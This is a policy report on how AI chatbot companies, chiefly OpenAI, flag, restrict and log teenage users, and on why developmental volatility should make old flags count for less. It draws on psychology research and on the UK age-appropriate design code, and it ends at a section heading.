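# How AI Safety Classifiers and Chatbots Should Treat Minors Whose Behaviour Is Still Forming

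## How a chatbot flags, restricts and logs a young user

The companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude monitor what people write, partly to catch users who may hurt themselves or someone else, and many apply extra rules to users under 18. In response to what it finds, a company may change the chatbot's answers, switch off features, close an account, or tell a parent or the police, and it keeps records throughout. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CR4T*, a proposal for safeguards aimed at adolescents, that most existing safeguards still rest on norms for adults. This matters because young people's moods, interests, identity and conduct change faster and less predictably than adults' do, a tendency this report calls developmental volatility. A record that would describe an adult fairly well for years may therefore be out of date within a month for a 15-year-old.

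### How many teens use chatbots

In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teens (here, users aged 13 to 17). McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Only about half of parents thought their own teen used chatbots. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59% of teens according to ETCentric's *Pew Research*, so this section takes its maker, OpenAI, as the main case.

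Newer figures are higher, though the questions differ. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers an October 2026 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In the survey, 77% of teens had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds had used one.

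It is much less clear how many young people confide in a chatbot. Pew found that 12% of teens had sought emotional support or advice from one. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used AI both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a student who asks a chatbot to organize an overwhelming amount of homework could count in the JED figure but would probably not call it emotional support. Students who turned to AI in distress also reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but the JED researchers could not tell whether the chatbots contributed or whether students already in distress sought them out. Either way, the conversations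 a company scans for danger include many from young people who are having a hard time.

### Sam

Sam is an invented 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT mainly for homework. One evening Sam writes a violent revenge story about classmates, and on another night that week Sam types a few lines about not wanting to be here any more. Within a week Sam is back to homework.

### From a message to a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) lists the tools the company uses to screen for violent content: classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and other monitoring systems, which cover both what users write and how they behave. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known files, so a match is nearly conclusive, but it can't assess a story a teenager has just made up. For new text, a company needs either a risk classifier, which scores messages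 or conversations for signs of harm such as self-harm or violence, or a reasoning model, which works through the text step by step before reaching a verdict.

Somebody at the company has to decide how high a classifier's score must be before the system attaches a flag, which marks a message, conversation or account as possibly needing a response or review. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless teenagers, so whoever sets it is judging which mistake is worse.

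It also matters whether the system scores single messages or patterns across them. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless alone and worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. Sam's week is an example. Many teenagers write gory stories, and many have a bleak night. Connecting the two messages suggests a 15-year-old who has imagined killing classmates and may not care about staying alive, a picture that is more alarming than either message alone but may be false.

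### From a flag to a human reviewer

Trained staff then review the flagged account or conversation. They read the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time because, according to OpenAI, automated systems can detect a signal without capturing intent or nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, lower its priority, pass the case on for closer review, or conclude that the user broke the rules, may carry out an act of violence, or both.

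OpenAI trains ChatGPT to tell fictional violence apart from threats and planning, so Sam's story may not break any rules. The reviewer must separately judge whether the classmates are in danger, with only what Sam typed to go on. In the process OpenAI describes, nobody talks to Sam or anyone who knows Sam before the reviewer decides, whereas a school counsellor given the same story would start with those conversations.

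OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm. Staff then assess the level of risk against structured criteria.

### What the company can do

The mildest action is to change the reply, usually before any human has seen the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and a router that moves conversations showing acute distress to models better suited to them. ChatGPT may then offer local crisis resources, encourage the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, or leave out dangerous details. Sam would probably notice only a change of tone. But An and colleagues argue that a flat refusal can leave a young person who was looking for help without a next step.

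A chatbot can also restrict a user by limiting what it will say or which features the user can reach, up to suspension. Many restrictions don't depend on what a particular teen has written. OpenAI estimates from account signals whether a user is under 18, and gives under-18s a more protected version with less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It defaults to that version when it is unsure of someone's age. If a teen agrees to link accounts with a parent, the parent can also set quiet hours or turn off chat history. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) that OpenAI relaunched the protected version in August 2026, while facing a series of lawsuits over harm to young people, including deaths.

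The rules tightened again on 30 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teens practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. Other new measures depend on conduct and apply to adults too. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. A pause can therefore result from a series of automated decisions, and a teenager who returns to the same horror story every evening for a fortnight seems a plausible candidate for one.

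A ban is more drastic. OpenAI can disable the account, close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. It says it has a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to commit violence. Users can appeal, but a teenager banned over a story would then have to argue that it was fiction.

Notification comes last, and means telling someone outside the conversation about a concern. In rare cases OpenAI alerts linked parents to signs of acute distress, without giving them the conversation. Since July 2026 it has also told them when it bans their teen over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). It contacts the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, in August 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect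 for privacy, though its October 2025 account of protections for teens does mention emergency responders. So OpenAI could contact different people about Sam's story than about Sam's bleak night.

This order of severity is rough. Some teenagers would much rather lose an account than have a parent hear about a very bad night. For others, contacting a parent is the only useful measure on the list, and a ban does harm because it cuts off a teenager in trouble from a service that might have pointed them to help.

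### What stays on record

Each of these steps depends on a log, a stored record of conversations, scores, flags or actions taken. Reviewers need these records to assess behaviour over time, and appeals require them too. OpenAI cannot pause an account after several ended chats unless it counts them, or recognise a banned user's new account unless it keeps something that identifies the old one. A company that logged less would have to give up some of these actions or carry them out more crudely.

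OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations and that ChatGPT can use in later ones. OpenAI keeps them separate from the chatbot's general memory, uses them only where a serious safety concern makes them relevant, and stores them for an unspecified limited time. In its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is hard to say how often the model still gets these cases wrong.

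The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages are good, but a summary could still get something wrong about a person, and OpenAI describes no obvious way for that person to correct it.

Suppose Sam asks a chemistry question about oxidisers the following Monday. Without a summary, the chatbot would treat it as homework. With a summary of the revenge story, it might treat the question as the next step in a plan and answer more guardedly, as designed. The summary could save lives if Sam really were planning something, but if Sam has moved on, the chatbot is relying on an outdated picture of Sam.

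### How other providers differ

According to An and colleagues, most deployed safeguards use a classifier to compare prompts or answers with a list of harm categories and then filter or refuse. Their examples include Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma.

Providers differ more visibly over whom they let in. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and said in December 2025 that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. Google instead expanded access that year, letting parents open Gemini to children under 13 through supervised accounts. Under Anthropic's policy, Sam would lose the account for being a minor, whatever the story contained.

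### How the system can be wrong

A false positive is a harmless case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a real case that it misses. In the autumn of 2026, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, checked for false negatives. They set up more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), no parent alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. The missing alerts do not show which stage failed. The classifier may have scored the messages too low, a reviewer may have dismissed them, or the accounts may not have been properly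 linked.

The base rate is the share of all the users a system checks who are really in danger. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are really in danger. When danger is rare, even a classifier that is seldom wrong can flag mostly users who are not in danger, because there are so many more of them. Positive predictive value is different from the share of real cases the system catches, so a system can catch nearly every teenager in danger even though most of the teenagers it flags are not.

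Companies publish very little that would let an outsider work out how their chatbots flag, restrict and log young users. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no baseline for comparison. The number does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous, how many dangerous people OpenAI missed, or how many of those referred were under 18. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which may help.

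All four terms also assume there is a settled fact about whether a case is real, which is a difficulty in a case like Sam's. The flag on the revenge story may be a false positive. The flag on the bleak night may be correct at first but out of date eight days later, while the log still holds it. Or the quiet week of homework may be misleading, and Sam may only have stopped writing things down. Nobody reading the account can be sure, so it is unclear which of these actions, if any, fits Sam, who may change a lot within a year.

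## How much adolescent behaviour changes, and what a flag can predict

Whether the flags on Sam's account still describe Sam a month later depends on how long the state behind them tends to last. Persistence is the chance that a state observed now still holds after a given time, so it can only be measured for a specific period. A dark mood at eleven at night may well last an hour but probably won't last a month. Psychologists have measured persistence for personality, rule-breaking and suicidal thoughts, and it differs a good deal among them.

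### What developmental volatility is

Developmental volatility means that behaviour changes both quickly and unpredictably, and the unpredictability is harder to deal with for anyone reading a teenager's messages. 14-year-olds calm down at different rates, so a reviewer can't simply allow for age. *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) describes an analogy that some personality researchers draw with height. Growth spurts arrive at different ages and change who is taller than whom, whereas adults mostly keep their rank.

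Researchers measure change in two ways. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average. Rank-order stability is how much individuals keep their positions relative to one another, usually measured as the correlation between the same people's scores at two different times. A flag singles out one person, so rank-order stability matters more here.

Volatility affects how long an observation of a person stays accurate. It is easy to confuse with vulnerability, immaturity and illness. Vulnerability is how badly something would hurt a person, and a recently bereaved 40-year-old can be very vulnerable but quite predictable. A vulnerable user needs care regardless of when the observation was made. Immaturity means that abilities such as planning and self-control are not fully developed. They mostly develop in one direction, so a teenager can be immature in much the same way for years. Illness,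 such as depression, may last or return over a long period, which can make an ill teenager's behaviour easier to predict than a healthy one's.

A teenager's behaviour can reflect a state that lasts hours or days, a phase that lasts months or a few years, or a trait that distinguishes them from other people over many years, though the boundaries between these are rough. Sam's revenge story could come from one humiliating afternoon, a year of reading horror, or a lasting coldness towards other people, and the text might be identical in each case.

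### Personality settles slowly

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. They estimated how closely people's rank on a trait matched their rank 6.7 years later. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place, and 0 would mean that the first test did not help predict the second. The right-hand column below converts each correlation into a chance, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, with 50% being no better than a coin toss.

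| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance that someone above the median is still above it |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | .31 | 60% |
| College years | .54 | 68% |
| 30 | .64 | 72% |
| 50 to 70 | .74 | 77% |

A childhood personality measurement predicts personality seven years later only somewhat better than chance. But the difference in stability between college students and 30-year-olds is smaller than the popular picture of teenage turbulence suggests, and personality is far from fixed even at 30.

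Newer findings are broadly similar. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005, estimated stability from 189 samples with 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little further gain after 25, an earlier plateau than Roberts and DelVecchio reported. Measures of maladaptive traits were less stable than measures of adaptive ones, which matters for chatbots because companies build risk classifiers to detect maladaptive behaviour. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a larger synthesis of 229 studies and 230,492 people, examined how much individuals differ in the way they change. These differences were largest in childhood and smaller in young adulthood, and they were widest for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood.

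*Stability of and change in substance use risk personality* reports that early adolescents' trait scores correlated across 18 months at about .50 in girls and .33 in boys. Hopelessness and sensitivity to anxiety were less stable than impulsivity and sensation seeking, and seemed to come in episodes. If that holds generally, a sign of despair in a teenager's chats should become outdated sooner than a sign of recklessness.

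*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) uses a correlation of .80 as the standard for diagnostic decisions about individuals. Tests of cognitive ability are among the most stable in psychology, but children's scores meet that standard only after age seven and over short intervals, while adults' scores meet it for more than five years. The personality figures in the table are below .80 at every age, so nobody's personality score would be stable enough over seven years for such a decision, and a teenager's would fall further short than an adult's.

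Other evidence points to stability. In *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?*, a study of peer effects in school classes, all of the Big Five traits (the five broad dimensions most personality researchers use) were highly stable between seventh and ninth grade. Self-image seems fairly steady too. *Rank-Order Stability of Domain-Specific Self-Esteem* (2024), a meta-analysis of 107,550 people aged 4 to 24, puts the stability of young people's views of their own looks, schoolwork, friendships and so on between .65 and .84, after correction for measurement error. But moods and conduct can fluctuate over two years of secondary school even while broad traits hold steady, and a chatbot conversation mostly records moods and conduct.

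### Most teenage rule-breaking stops

Crime rises steeply through the teens, peaks at about 17 and then falls. Moffitt (1993), in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, reports that the number of active offenders drops by more than half by the early twenties, and that almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped by 28. She explained the curve as a mix of two groups. A small life-course-persistent group behaves antisocially from early childhood into adulthood, and a much larger adolescence-limited group does so for only a few years in adolescence.

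Her evidence came from 1,037 New Zealand children born in 1972 and 1973, whom researchers assessed every two years from the age of 3 to 15. About 5% of the boys scored above average for antisocial behaviour at all seven assessments, and parents, teachers and the boys themselves all rated them as very antisocial. Two thirds of the other boys also scored above average at some point, but only at one or two ages or according to only one of these sources. Between 11 and 15, about a third of the boys became delinquent for the first time.

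By 15 these newcomers had broken as many kinds of law as the persistent boys, about as often, and had appeared in juvenile court as many times. Behaviour before adolescence distinguished the two groups, but a snapshot at 15 could not. Moffitt also cites Elliott and Huizinga, who tried to identify future career offenders among American teenagers at the time of their first arrest. Using the offence, age, sex, race, class, delinquent friends and attitudes, they did no better than chance. Adding emotional problems and the extremity of the teenager's self-reported delinquency improved prediction by only 7% beyond chance.

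A flag is a snapshot of this kind. A system that reads months of conversation has more information than those criminologists had and might predict better, but a company would have to follow flagged teenagers into adulthood to show that it does.

Some rule-breaking is nearly universal. In *Male Antisocial Behaviour in Adolescence and Beyond*, Moffitt (2018) reports that more than 90% of males aged 15 to 19 say they break laws. *The role of contextual factors, school-related attitudes and behavioural traits* reports a survey of both sexes in which 61.2% of adolescents admitted at least one antisocial act in their lives and 29.4% said they had seriously hurt someone. A teenager who makes such an admission in a chat is therefore not unusual, though the admission is alarming.

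In the 2018 article, Moffitt counts more than 100 longitudinal studies whose results fit the two-group theory reasonably well. They usually find at least three groups: people who rarely offend, people whose offending peaks in adolescence, and a small chronic group. Moffitt warns that the theory dates from an era of street crime and that research is needed on whether it applies to digital natives. None of this work shows how often someone who types a violent story to a chatbot goes on to commit violence.

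The theory's critics accept that most offending stops, but doubt that people who start in adolescence come through unharmed. Fairchild, Goozen and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*, reviewed 61 studies and concluded that "adolescence-limited" is a misnomer, because severe antisocial behaviour that begins in the teens often has a poor prognosis. They also found that 50–70% of children with early conduct problems outgrow them by adolescence.

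The review also cites a study that followed young people with conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression or serious rule-breaking. At age 24, 54.2% of those whose disorder had begun in childhood and lasted into adolescence met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, a lasting disregard for the rights of others, compared with 15.5% of those whose disorder began in adolescence. Most of the adolescent starters, and nearly half of the group with the worst outlook, did not meet the criteria.

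The DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, has a rule that fits these numbers. It bars clinicians from diagnosing antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18, and in adults it requires signs of conduct disorder before age 15. A clinician can still diagnose conduct disorder in a 14-year-old and start treatment that week, but has to wait before judging what sort of adult the 14-year-old will be.

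### Suicidal thoughts shift within hours

Suicidal thoughts change much faster. Researchers track them with ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) prompted 51 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 18 seven times a day for a week. The teenagers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, changed by more than four points between consecutive answers in 14% of cases and by more than eight points in 2%. Scores tended to be higher in the evening than in the morning.

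About 42% of the variation in scores was within the same person over the week, and 58% was between people. A single reading therefore gave some indication of who was generally worse off, but it was a poor guide to how a teenager would feel later that day. Some participants' scores barely changed all week. The figures may not apply to a teenager who uses a chatbot for homework and has one bleak night, because nearly three quarters of the participants had attempted suicide before and the hospitals excluded anyone at acute risk.

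The same pattern appears in *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of momentary assessment in suicide research. Within four to eight hours, about a third of ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation of that person's own scores. The review also found that how much a person's suicidal thoughts fluctuate was stable over 24 months, so a short episode can be part of a lasting tendency.

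It is less clear that any of this is specific to adolescence, since adults' suicidal thoughts also swing within hours. Großmann and colleagues note that researchers assume the swings are larger in adolescents, but few have checked.

Teenagers also report their own past states unreliably. In *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, 48 adolescents reported suicidal thoughts by phone during a two-week period. Afterwards, 20 of them said in a survey that they had had no such thoughts, and 17 said so in an interview. Those who denied the thoughts had reported them less often at the time, so some may have forgotten a brief low, and others may not have wanted to say. If Sam later tells a reviewer that the bleak night never happened, Sam may believe it, and the flag may still have been right.

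### Why adolescents change

Adolescent behaviour seems to change in large part because teenagers' surroundings change a lot. Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 studies of 21,057 sibling pairs, some of them twins, to separate genetic from environmental sources of stability. They found that personality becomes steadier with age mainly through the environment, whose contribution grows from near zero in early childhood to a moderate level in adulthood. One theory they discuss is that adults' personalities settle partly because adults keep the same job and partner from year to year. Teenagers change schools and friends, often without choosing to. A chatbot company sees a teenager's messages but may not know that they stopped because the teenager changed schools.

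Brain development offers a second account. In dual-systems theories, which the psychologists Laurence Steinberg and B. J. Casey did much to develop, sensitivity to rewards and peers jumps around puberty while self-control matures slowly into the twenties, and risk-taking peaks in between. Critics such as Daniel Romer reply that much teenage risk-taking is ordinary exploration, and that the dangerous kind is concentrated in a minority who already showed weak self-control in childhood. This kind of brain research mostly compares age groups, so it can help explain why 16-year-olds as a group take more risks than 30-year-olds, but it doesn't help anyone decide which 16-year-old to worry about.

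Teenagers also change because they are trying things out. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson saw working out an identity as the central task of adolescence and thought that young people need a period in which they can try on roles without being held to them. In the 1960s the psychologist James Marcia made this measurable by asking whether a young person had explored alternatives and whether they had committed to any. He used the term "moratorium" for those who are exploring but have not committed. A teenager in moratorium may argue for an ideology and drop it a few days later, or write as a murderer to see what it feels like. Repeated statements of belief are reasonable evidence of what an adult believes, but weaker evidence for a teenager in moratorium. They still count for something, because some people do commit to what they tried on.

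### Why long-range prediction of suicide fails

In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 365 longitudinal studies of suicide risk, covering 16 types of risk factor, including demographics, past suicidal behaviour and biomarkers. *Suicide risk assessment*, a later article on what the unpredictability of suicide means for clinicians, reports the main results. Any single factor predicted suicide attempts and deaths only marginally better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years of research. The article makes the fair point that no therapist would judge a patient on one factor alone.

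Models that combine risk factors still predict suicide deaths poorly. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, a protocol for a review of monitoring through phones and wearable devices, cites an earlier review in which most models had a positive predictive value of 0.01 or less for suicide death. This means that at most one in a hundred of the people those models flagged died by suicide, largely because suicide is so rare.

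A flag on Sam's bleak night can still be useful, because these studies mostly tested prediction over much longer periods. *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), a related meta-analysis from Franklin's group, covered 159 studies with an average follow-up of 9.4 years. It is nearly impossible to predict from one assessment whether someone will attempt suicide in the next decade. It is much easier to judge whether someone who has just typed that they don't want to be here needs a response tonight, and a wrong answer can do far more harm. The research gives good reason to distrust a risk label that lasts for years, but little reason to ignore a message sent a minute ago.

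### Should an old flag count for less?

The case for giving a flag on a minor less weight as it ages is that many troubling behaviours in adolescence are temporary, and a flag is informative only while the state behind it lasts.

The premise that many adolescent behaviours pass is well supported for rule-breaking, which most teenagers stop, but weaker for bullying. *Stability and Change of Bullying Behavior in Children and Adolescents* (Chu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pooled 197 longitudinal studies with 286,853 participants and found that both bullying others and being bullied were highly stable, more so at older ages. Both were less stable over longer intervals between assessments. Episodes of suicidal thoughts pass, but it is doubtful that the tendency to have them does. The premise therefore has to be checked for each kind of flag, and a company that assumed everything it flags fades at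 the same rate would be wrong about most of it.

The second premise gets the main point right, but "only while the state lasts" is too strong. *Stability of and change in substance use risk personality* notes that a trait's power to predict later behaviour depends on how stable the trait is. A flag still carries some information after the state has ended, because a teenager who was suicidal in March is more likely than a classmate to be suicidal in June, even after a good April. The risk that a correct flag indicates falls over time towards the ordinary risk for someone that age, and may stay somewhat above it for years. This decline doesn't apply to a false positive, which was wrong from the first day.

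With that correction, the conclusion holds for adults as well as minors. The difference is mostly that the fading is faster in minors, and the evidence for this is strong for delinquency, moderate for personality and thin for suicidal thoughts. Setting an expiry date for a record requires a separate calculation that also accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Some teenagers do persist

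One objection is that if flags fade, a company could forget the minority who really are dangerous or in lasting trouble. *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior* (Popli, Maughan and Rowe, 2025) gives this objection some support. The study followed up about 6,000 people born in Britain in one week of April 1970, whose parents had rated their behaviour at 5, 10 and 16. At 46, those whose antisocial behaviour had first appeared at 16 were doing worse than those who had never scored high, with more arrests and more smoking, among other things. Those whose behaviour had persisted from childhood were also doing worse. The paper concludes that antisocial behaviour in young people "is not transient".

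That wording overstates the results. In the same cohort, 18% scored high at 5 or 10, and about three fifths of those no longer did at 16. Most of the mid-life outcomes are also other kinds of trouble, such as poor health or unstable relationships, and misconduct that ends can still leave someone without an education or with a criminal record. These findings are a good reason to help a teenager early but a weaker one to treat that person as a threat years later.

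Keeping the old flag would also do little to find the minority whose behaviour persists. In most cases they will produce new evidence, which a company that attends to recent conduct will see. Moffitt needed a long history to tell her groups apart, but this is not a reason to keep everything, because her history consisted of repeated ratings by parents, teachers and the boys themselves from the age of three. A chatbot's log usually starts in the teens and comes from one informant, who may be writing fiction, so it cannot replace that history however long the company keeps it.

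Someone who continues the behaviour but stops mentioning it to the chatbot will look just like someone who has recovered, and no rule about old flags can fix that.

### Fast change can also mean fast escalation

The second objection is that if teenagers change quickly, a calm one can quickly become dangerous. This is correct, and more serious than the objection about persistence. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* points out that first thoughts of suicide often come years before an attempt, while the move from thinking to acting often happens within days or hours. A company that reasoned "it will probably pass" about a new message would therefore be misusing the developmental evidence.

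But the objection is compatible with letting flags fade, because it concerns new flags and fading applies to old ones. Fast escalation does make an old all-clear less reliable. If a reviewer dismisses a flag on Sam in October, by December that dismissal should count for about as little as an October flag would. A period without flags also becomes weaker evidence over time. A company that let flags expire but not all-clears would be accounting for volatility only when it favours the user.

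### Acting now and judging later

A new sign of danger deserves a prompt response because the dangerous period may be short. But adolescent behaviour changes quickly, and the sign may be false or already fading, so any judgement about the young person should be tentative. The best responses therefore do little harm if the company is wrong, such as asking directly, continuing the conversation and pointing to help.

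Asking about suicidal thoughts more than once is also worthwhile, because they may change widely within a day. According to *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress*, assessments weeks or months apart are poorly suited to thoughts that change this quickly, and no data so far indicate that frequent asking does harm. Those data come from studies in which researchers asked the questions and participants had agreed to be asked. A chatbot that repeatedly raised suicide with a teenager who wanted help with algebra might well have worse effects.

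Judgements about the person should be slower. A log can record that a teenager "wrote a revenge story about classmates" on a given date, and that will stay true. "Violent user" describes a trait, which one week of messages cannot establish. Before a company treats a teenager's conduct as a pattern, it should look for repetition some time apart and, preferably, a report from someone else. The New Zealand researchers had seven assessments and three kinds of informant before they called a boy persistent.

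Sam's bleak night called for a response that night and probably another question within a day or two, whatever Sam said about it afterwards. When Sam asks about oxidisers the following Monday, the revenge story is recent enough that some extra care is reasonable. If Sam asks the same thing a year later and has written nothing similar since, the story should make very little difference to the answer.

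## What age-appropriate design codes require and what they have achieved

In Britain, the flag on Sam's revenge story would be personal data about a child. UK law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The UK's age-appropriate design code, the best known of its kind, is a set of legal standards that explains what this law means for online services children are likely to use. The code was written mostly with social media feeds and advertising in mind. In 2026 several American states passed laws specifically about chatbots, and some of those laws borrow heavily from the British approach.

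### The UK Children's Code

The Data Protection Act 2018 required Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write an age-appropriate design code, largely because Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, had campaigned for it. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. The code covers most online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those not aimed at them. Ignoring the code isn't automatically illegal, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

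| Standard | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Best interests | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design |
| 2. Impact assessments | Assess and reduce the risks to children |
| 3. Age-appropriate application | Establish age with a certainty that suits the risk, or apply the standards to everyone |
| 4. Transparency | Explain data use briefly, in language that suits the child's age |
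| 5. Detrimental use | Avoid uses of data shown to harm children's wellbeing |
| 6. Policies | Enforce its own published rules |
| 7. Default settings | Start with high privacy |
| 8. Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what the child's chosen activity needs |
| 9. Data sharing | Share children's data only for a compelling reason |
| 10. Geolocation | Leave location tracking off by default |
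| 11. Parental controls | Make it obvious to the child when a parent is monitoring |
| 12. Profiling | Leave profiling off by default |
| 13. Nudges | Avoid steering children towards weaker privacy |
| 14. Connected toys | Apply the code to toys and devices too |
| 15. Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights |

The code's profiling standard matters most for a chatbot that scores its users. UK law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things about a person, such as their health or behaviour. That seems to cover both age prediction and a risk classifier that scores Sam's messages for signs of self-harm. But the code allows profiling to be on by default where there is a compelling reason, and the ICO accepts safeguarding and age assurance as reasons. A company could therefore keep scoring Sam for safety, but it would have much more trouble justifying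 using those scores to make the product more engaging.

Under data minimisation, a company could use a chemistry question to answer it, but would need a separate justification for keeping a record of Sam's moods since spring. High-privacy defaults would probably require memory and the use of chats for training to be switched off at first.

The best interests standard is the hardest to apply. It works well when a child's interests conflict with a company's, as they often do in advertising, but it gives much less guidance when two of the child's own interests conflict. For example, safety monitoring could help keep Sam alive, but it would also intrude on Sam's private thoughts.

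The ICO has already applied these ideas to a chatbot. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. The case showed that the ICO can make a chatbot company consider children more carefully, but not whether the chatbot became safer.

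### Evolving capacities

The best interests standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that every UN member state except the United States has ratified. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. Article 5 adds that parents should guide children in a way that fits their evolving capacities, so children should have more say over their own lives as they mature. For example, a parent may reasonably read a seven-year-old's messages, but needs a much better reason to read a 17-year-old's.

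In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the treaty published General Comment 25, its interpretation of children's rights online. It isn't binding, but regulators use it. The committee wants companies and governments to match protections to a child's stage of development, and parental monitoring to be proportionate. It also says digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or done without the child's knowledge. This is a problem for chatbot companies that scan every conversation for danger, because that scanning is routine by design. Their best defence is probably that a machine reads most of the messages, a person reads very few, and the company tells teenagers this clearly. I expect the committee would want more than a line in the terms of service.

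Age-appropriate design codes mostly address children's evolving capacities, not the volatility of their development. Legislators can approximate growing capacities with age bands, and the UK code suggests five, the last two being 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. Age bands don't account for volatility, so a company could follow all of them and still have an outdated picture of a particular child.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the law slightly closer to accounting for behaviour that is still forming. It now requires online services that children are likely to use to consider that children's needs differ by age and stage of development, but it still treats development as a matter of stages.

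### What changed after the code

In the weeks before the September 2021 deadline, several large companies changed their products. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s. YouTube turned off autoplay for 13- to 17-year-olds and made their uploads private by default, Google switched off location history for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. Many of these changes applied worldwide, so the British code may have affected children outside Britain.

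In the most systematic count, made in 2024, former deputy information commissioner Steve Wood identified 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The annual number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year the code took full effect.

The timing is weak evidence that the code caused the changes and weaker evidence that children benefited. Politicians and journalists in several countries were also pressing the same companies that year. Wood had helped to run the regulator that wrote the code, and the research centre that published his count is a joint venture with 5Rights, the charity that Kidron founded. The count relies on what companies announced, and it doesn't show how many teenagers switched the settings back or whether anyone slept better. A convincing evaluation would compare similar children with and without the changes, which is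 difficult when a company changes its product for everyone at once.

Enforcement has mostly concerned younger children. In 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for using under-13s' data without parental consent, but that conduct predated the code's compliance deadline. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million and the owner of Imgur, an image-sharing site, about £247,000, again largely over under-13s and missing age checks. In March 2025 the ICO began investigating how TikTok uses 13- to 17-year-olds' data to recommend videos, which is much closer to the profiling a chatbot company does.

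The code seems to have been good at changing settings that a company can switch on or off, but there is little evidence yet about how well it governs a company's judgements about individual teenagers.

### California's copy and the First Amendment

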